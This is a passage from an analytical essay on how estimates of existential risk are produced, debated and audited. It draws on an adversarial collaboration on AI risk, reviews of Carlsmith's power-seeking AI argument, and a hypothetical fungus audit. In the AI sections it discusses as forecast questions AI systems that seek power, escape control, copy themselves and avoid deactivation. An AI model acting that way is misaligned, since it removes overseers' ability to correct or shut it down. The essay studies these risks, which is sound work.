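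Funnel plots can also be lopsided without selective reporting. Climate damage might turn out to be extremely high, which gives the estimates a long upper tail. Studies that put more weight on the distant future also tend to produce higher and less certain estimates. Havranek and colleagues checked for both problems by allowing for lopsided margins of error and differences in study design, and still found signs of selective reporting.

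This method works poorly for estimates of extinction risk, because most of them have no standard error. Ord says that his figures could be wrong by a factor of three, but that range is itself a judgement and could be distorted in the same way as the figures. There is also no usual threshold that an estimate must pass to be published. Because a probability can't fall below zero, uncertain estimates of a small risk can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so a plot of percentages would look lopsided even if every estimate had been published.

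A more practical check is to compare the estimates people chose to publish with those from people who were asked. Hadshar lists six outside estimates of the risk from AI beside the tournament's results. The six range from 0.0005 to 10 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the tournament's AI experts and 0.38 per cent for its superforecasters. Selective publication could explain the difference, since someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to write about it. But several of the six cover more than extinction or use different dates, and the tournament's participants weren't a random sample either. A better comparison would come from asking a random sample of researchers the same question, including those who had never published an estimate, and paying them enough that nearly all answered.

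## Testing the community: outside review and separation of interests

A random sample would show what researchers think, but would not explain why people who have read the same arguments give estimates that differ by a factor of 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's persuasion tournament failed to bring the estimates of worried and sceptical forecasters closer together. Some readers blamed the format, which gave participants little time for any one risk, so the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject.

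*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people worried about AI debated with eleven who were much less worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's view.

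The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined that as extinction, or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Unlike Ord's definition, its definition leaves out dystopias.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
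| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

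By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. The two groups also agreed that very capable AI is coming. They disagreed about how soon it would dominate the world (the median date was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics), how likely it was to develop goals that would lead it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

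Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible reason why long discussion changed participants' views so little. But small changes are common when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried it. About 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

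### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 25 per cent. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise to 1 per cent.

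Yet learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points on average. Most of that change would come from the worried person becoming less worried if the answer was no.

This can be reasonable, even if it looks stubborn, because arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to change her mind. Her estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent therefore can't expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent, since a greater chance would by itself bring the average above 0.1 per cent.

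Another question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates. The worried group would have found this very informative, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it wouldn't affect them at all. Participants on both sides expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That may be sensible, because a trusted colleague probably wouldn't change their mind without new evidence. But a mistake within one group could last a long time if each member is waiting for the others to reconsider first.

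The project wasn't fully independent of the people who fund work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which funds a lot of that work, paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the worried participants and some of the sceptics' reading. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. But the institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the participants' forecasts under aliases, so readers who doubt the analysis can redo it.

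### Reviews of a single argument

A reviewer can also take one argument and put a probability on each of its steps. Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, published such an argument about AI in 2021. It has six premises: that people will be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning by 2070, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that systems that don't seek power will be much harder to build than ones that do, that some systems will seek power in very harmful ways, that this will leave nearly all of humanity powerless, and that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. He assigned probabilities of 65, 40 and 95 per cent to the last three premises, each assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the probabilities of all six gave about 5 per cent.

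Carlsmith called this a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post that introduced the argument. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary by other writers, notes that a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews and published twelve of them. The reviewers included people who work on AI safety, two anonymous computer specialists, and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad, so the foundation looked beyond its friends. But it chose whom to ask, and a thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, didn't want the comments published.

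In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was much too low. He used three steps instead of six, with probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. He thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's six steps suggest that many things have to go wrong for it to be in danger.

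Open Philanthropy then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to have 21 superforecasters assess the premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that their overall estimate was 1 per cent. They gave the fifth premise 5 per cent, compared with his 40, and the sixth 40 per cent, compared with his 95. Those two differences alone would make their overall estimate 19 times lower than his, but it was only five times lower. That may be because multiplying the median estimates for each premise doesn't necessarily give the median overall estimate, or because the superforecasters found other premises more plausible than he did.

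They also gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 per cent chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4 per cent by 2200. This is compatible with the 1 per cent estimate, which covers only the years to 2070, but a newspaper could quote either figure as the superforecasters' view. Carlsmith moved a little towards their estimates.

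The range from 1 to 77 per cent shows that careful readers can draw very different conclusions from the same report. Comparing their answers premise by premise shows where to look for evidence. Carlsmith and the superforecasters should argue about whether AI systems that seek power could overpower everyone, because their estimates for that premise differ by a factor of eight.

But the range doesn't show who is right, or how opinion is distributed among experts nobody asked. A funder can't safely average its two ends either, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 1 and 77 per cent is 39 per cent, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 9 per cent. Someone who knew the answers before choosing a method could pick the method that gave the result she wanted.

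### Who chooses the question

In both exercises, the organisers decided what counted as a catastrophe and who should judge its probability. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that existential-risk researchers have made these choices in ways that most people wouldn't endorse. They call the field's dominant outlook techno-utopian. Its adherents value a future with vast numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings, so they count losing that future as an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's original definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe even if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress.

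An estimate of existential risk mixes a forecast with a judgement about which futures are worth having. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, and to study the probability of extinction separately from how bad it would be. Readers who reject the values can then still use the forecast. The separation can also help reduce motivated reasoning, because a forecaster who doesn't have to defend a view of the far future has one less reason to want a particular answer.

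They also want more varied methods. Existential-risk researchers tend to ask which hazard could kill everyone. Disaster researchers also ask who is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and whether the response could make things worse. A moderate volcanic eruption near critical infrastructure might set off a chain of failures that does a lot of harm, although it would never appear on a list of threats to the species. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch, a response that could itself increase the danger.

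Finally, Cremer and Kemp want more people to take part in decisions about existential risk. They suggest citizens' assemblies, surveys, a more diverse field, and public approval before governments adopt the field's recommendations. They argue that ordinary citizens would bear the risks and would be less likely than a small group of theorists to approve extreme measures. They also note that the field relies heavily on a few very rich donors, and count $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021.

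A defender of the field can reply that much of its work doesn't depend on techno-utopian values. Killing the 8 billion people now alive would be terrible on almost any moral theory, as Cremer and Kemp accept, and even a small reduction in the risk of that happening can justify a large budget. Their criticism is stronger against projects that are worthwhile only if trillions of people live later.

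Their case for diversity also has a weakness. They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers beat groups of the best individuals. But the model assumes that the group can tell when a member has found a better solution. Nobody can tell which estimate of extinction risk is better, and the public's estimates depend heavily on the format of the question. Citizens are better placed to decide how much risk they will accept than to estimate it. They may also underrate harm to people not yet born, who can't take part in an assembly.

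Cremer and Kemp worry that subjective probabilities sound more scientific than they are. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger defends publishing them because people who debate policy on these risks already rely on forecasts without stating them. Both concerns are reasonable, and publishing each estimate with its assumptions largely addresses them.

### Prizes, salaries and discarded threats

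A funder that wants to know where its estimates are wrong can pay people to find the errors. Prizes for criticism work best when many people might spot an error with little effort. They are less suited to in-depth work, because a $50,000 prize with a 1 in 100 chance of winning has an expected value of $500, and few experts will give up three months for that. Commissioning reviews for a fixed fee works better for this.

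A contest's rules matter more than the size of its prize. Suppose an estimate contains ten errors that cancel out, five that each double it and five that each halve it. If the prize is only for showing that the estimate is too high, critics will find the five that double it, and correcting those will make the estimate too low by a factor of 32. A fair contest pays for finding errors in both directions. It also needs outside judges, because entrants who expect the funder's staff to judge them will tend to choose criticisms the staff will find acceptable.

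Separating estimation from fundraising addresses a different pressure, the financial one. An organisation could guarantee its forecasters' salaries for five years whatever they find, keep them from learning which estimate would win a grant, and let fundraisers quote the forecasters' figures but not edit them. This wouldn't remove the beliefs that brought the forecasters into the field. Complete separation would also exclude many of the people who know most, so some forecasters will need to come from inside the community.

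Researchers could also publish a list of the threats they considered and dropped. The more threats a researcher looks at, the more inflated her top estimate tends to be, as in titotal's simulation. Readers who see only the threats a field still worries about can't tell how many it has considered. For each discarded threat, the list should give the last estimate, the reason for dropping it, and what would justify reconsidering it. The list should omit details that might help somebody build a weapon, but the number and general type of threats would usually be safe to publish.

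### An audit of a research field

Researchers in a hypothetical field study whether an engineered fungus could destroy the world's wheat, rice and maize and starve everyone. They want $40 million for three projects, and a donor hires an auditor to check their case.

The auditor begins by listing every published estimate with its outcome and date. Of the twelve she finds, seven either have no end date or concern a collapse or a famine that kills a billion people. The other five put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1, 0.5, 4, 4 and 4 per cent.

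She then asks where each estimate came from. All three 4 per cent estimates trace back to the same workshop talk, so she has three separate estimates instead of five. The median falls from 4 to 0.5 per cent, and the mean from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent. She uses the mean because the donor is calculating expected value.

Next she removes the astronomical stake. The table compares the cost of saving a life when 10^16 future people count with the cost when only the 8 billion people now alive count. The donor could otherwise save a life for $5,000.

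| Project | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Cost per life, counting 10^16 people | Cost per life, people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding resistant crops | $20 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 cents | $1,700 |
| Monitoring farmland | $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 cents | $8,300 |
| Study of a seed vault on the Moon | $10 million | 1 in 100 million | $7 | $8 million |

All three projects look cost-effective when future people are counted, but only the crop breeding beats the alternative without them. Monitoring might still be worth funding if it also catches ordinary crop diseases. The Moon study could still be justified, but its supporters have to argue for both a vast future population and the figure of 1 in 100 million.

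The auditor now wants an opinion from people who gain nothing from either answer. She draws twenty names by lot from plant pathologists and historians of famine outside the field, and pays each a fixed fee in advance. They see the evidence but not the field's estimates, and give a probability for each step. To catch reviewers who call everything unlikely or can't handle small numbers, she also asks about rare events whose frequency is known. The reviewers' average estimate for extinction by 2100 is 0.6 per cent. At that probability, the crop breeding costs about $4,200 per life, so it only just passes.

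Before anyone collects more evidence, she asks the field's leaders what would lower their estimate. They accept the reviewers' 0.6 per cent as a starting point and propose a greenhouse trial to see whether one fungus can infect all three cereals. They think it has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, which would raise their estimate to 2.2 per cent. If it fails, their estimate should fall to 0.2 per cent, because

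$$0.2 \times 2.2\% + 0.8 \times 0.2\% = 0.6\%$$

If they had said that success would alarm them but failure would change nothing, their answers would have contradicted each other. They also agree in writing that the donor should stop paying for the crop breeding if the trial fails, because at 0.2 per cent the breeding would cost $12,500 per life.

### The same audit for a company

Now suppose a company sells a fungus of this type as a weedkiller and says it is safe. The auditor finds five safety reports. Three say there is "no evidence" of danger, which isn't a probability. The other two put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million, but for a single year of use. Over the 74 years to 2100, that comes to about 1 in 135,000, or about 59,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Both reports rely on the same model, which the company's consultant built.

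The company inflates the weedkiller's benefits, though it doesn't rely on an astronomical number of future people to do so. It says the weedkiller will end hunger and save 10 million lives. The auditor counts only the higher yields that farmers have measured in trials, and estimates that it will save 40,000 lives by 2100. With her figure, the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit, even using the company's own estimate of the risk.

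She chooses outside reviewers by lot and pays them in the same way. She asks the company which hazards it considered and dismissed, and what would raise its estimate. An accident would be a poor trigger, because even a dangerous product could easily go ten years without one. Finding live spores a kilometre from a test field would be a better trigger, provided the company agrees in advance to suspend sales if that happens.

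The donor cannot learn from either audit whether the fungus would kill everyone. The reviewers may share a mistake with the people they are checking, and researchers who all copied their estimates from one workshop may have copied a good one. If the auditor found a message in which the field's founder admitted that she needed a frightening number to keep her laboratory open, that would be a reason to stop relying on her judgement and check her work again, but it would not be evidence about whether the fungus can infect rice. Similarly, a company chemist whose bonus depends on sales may still have taken correct measurements.
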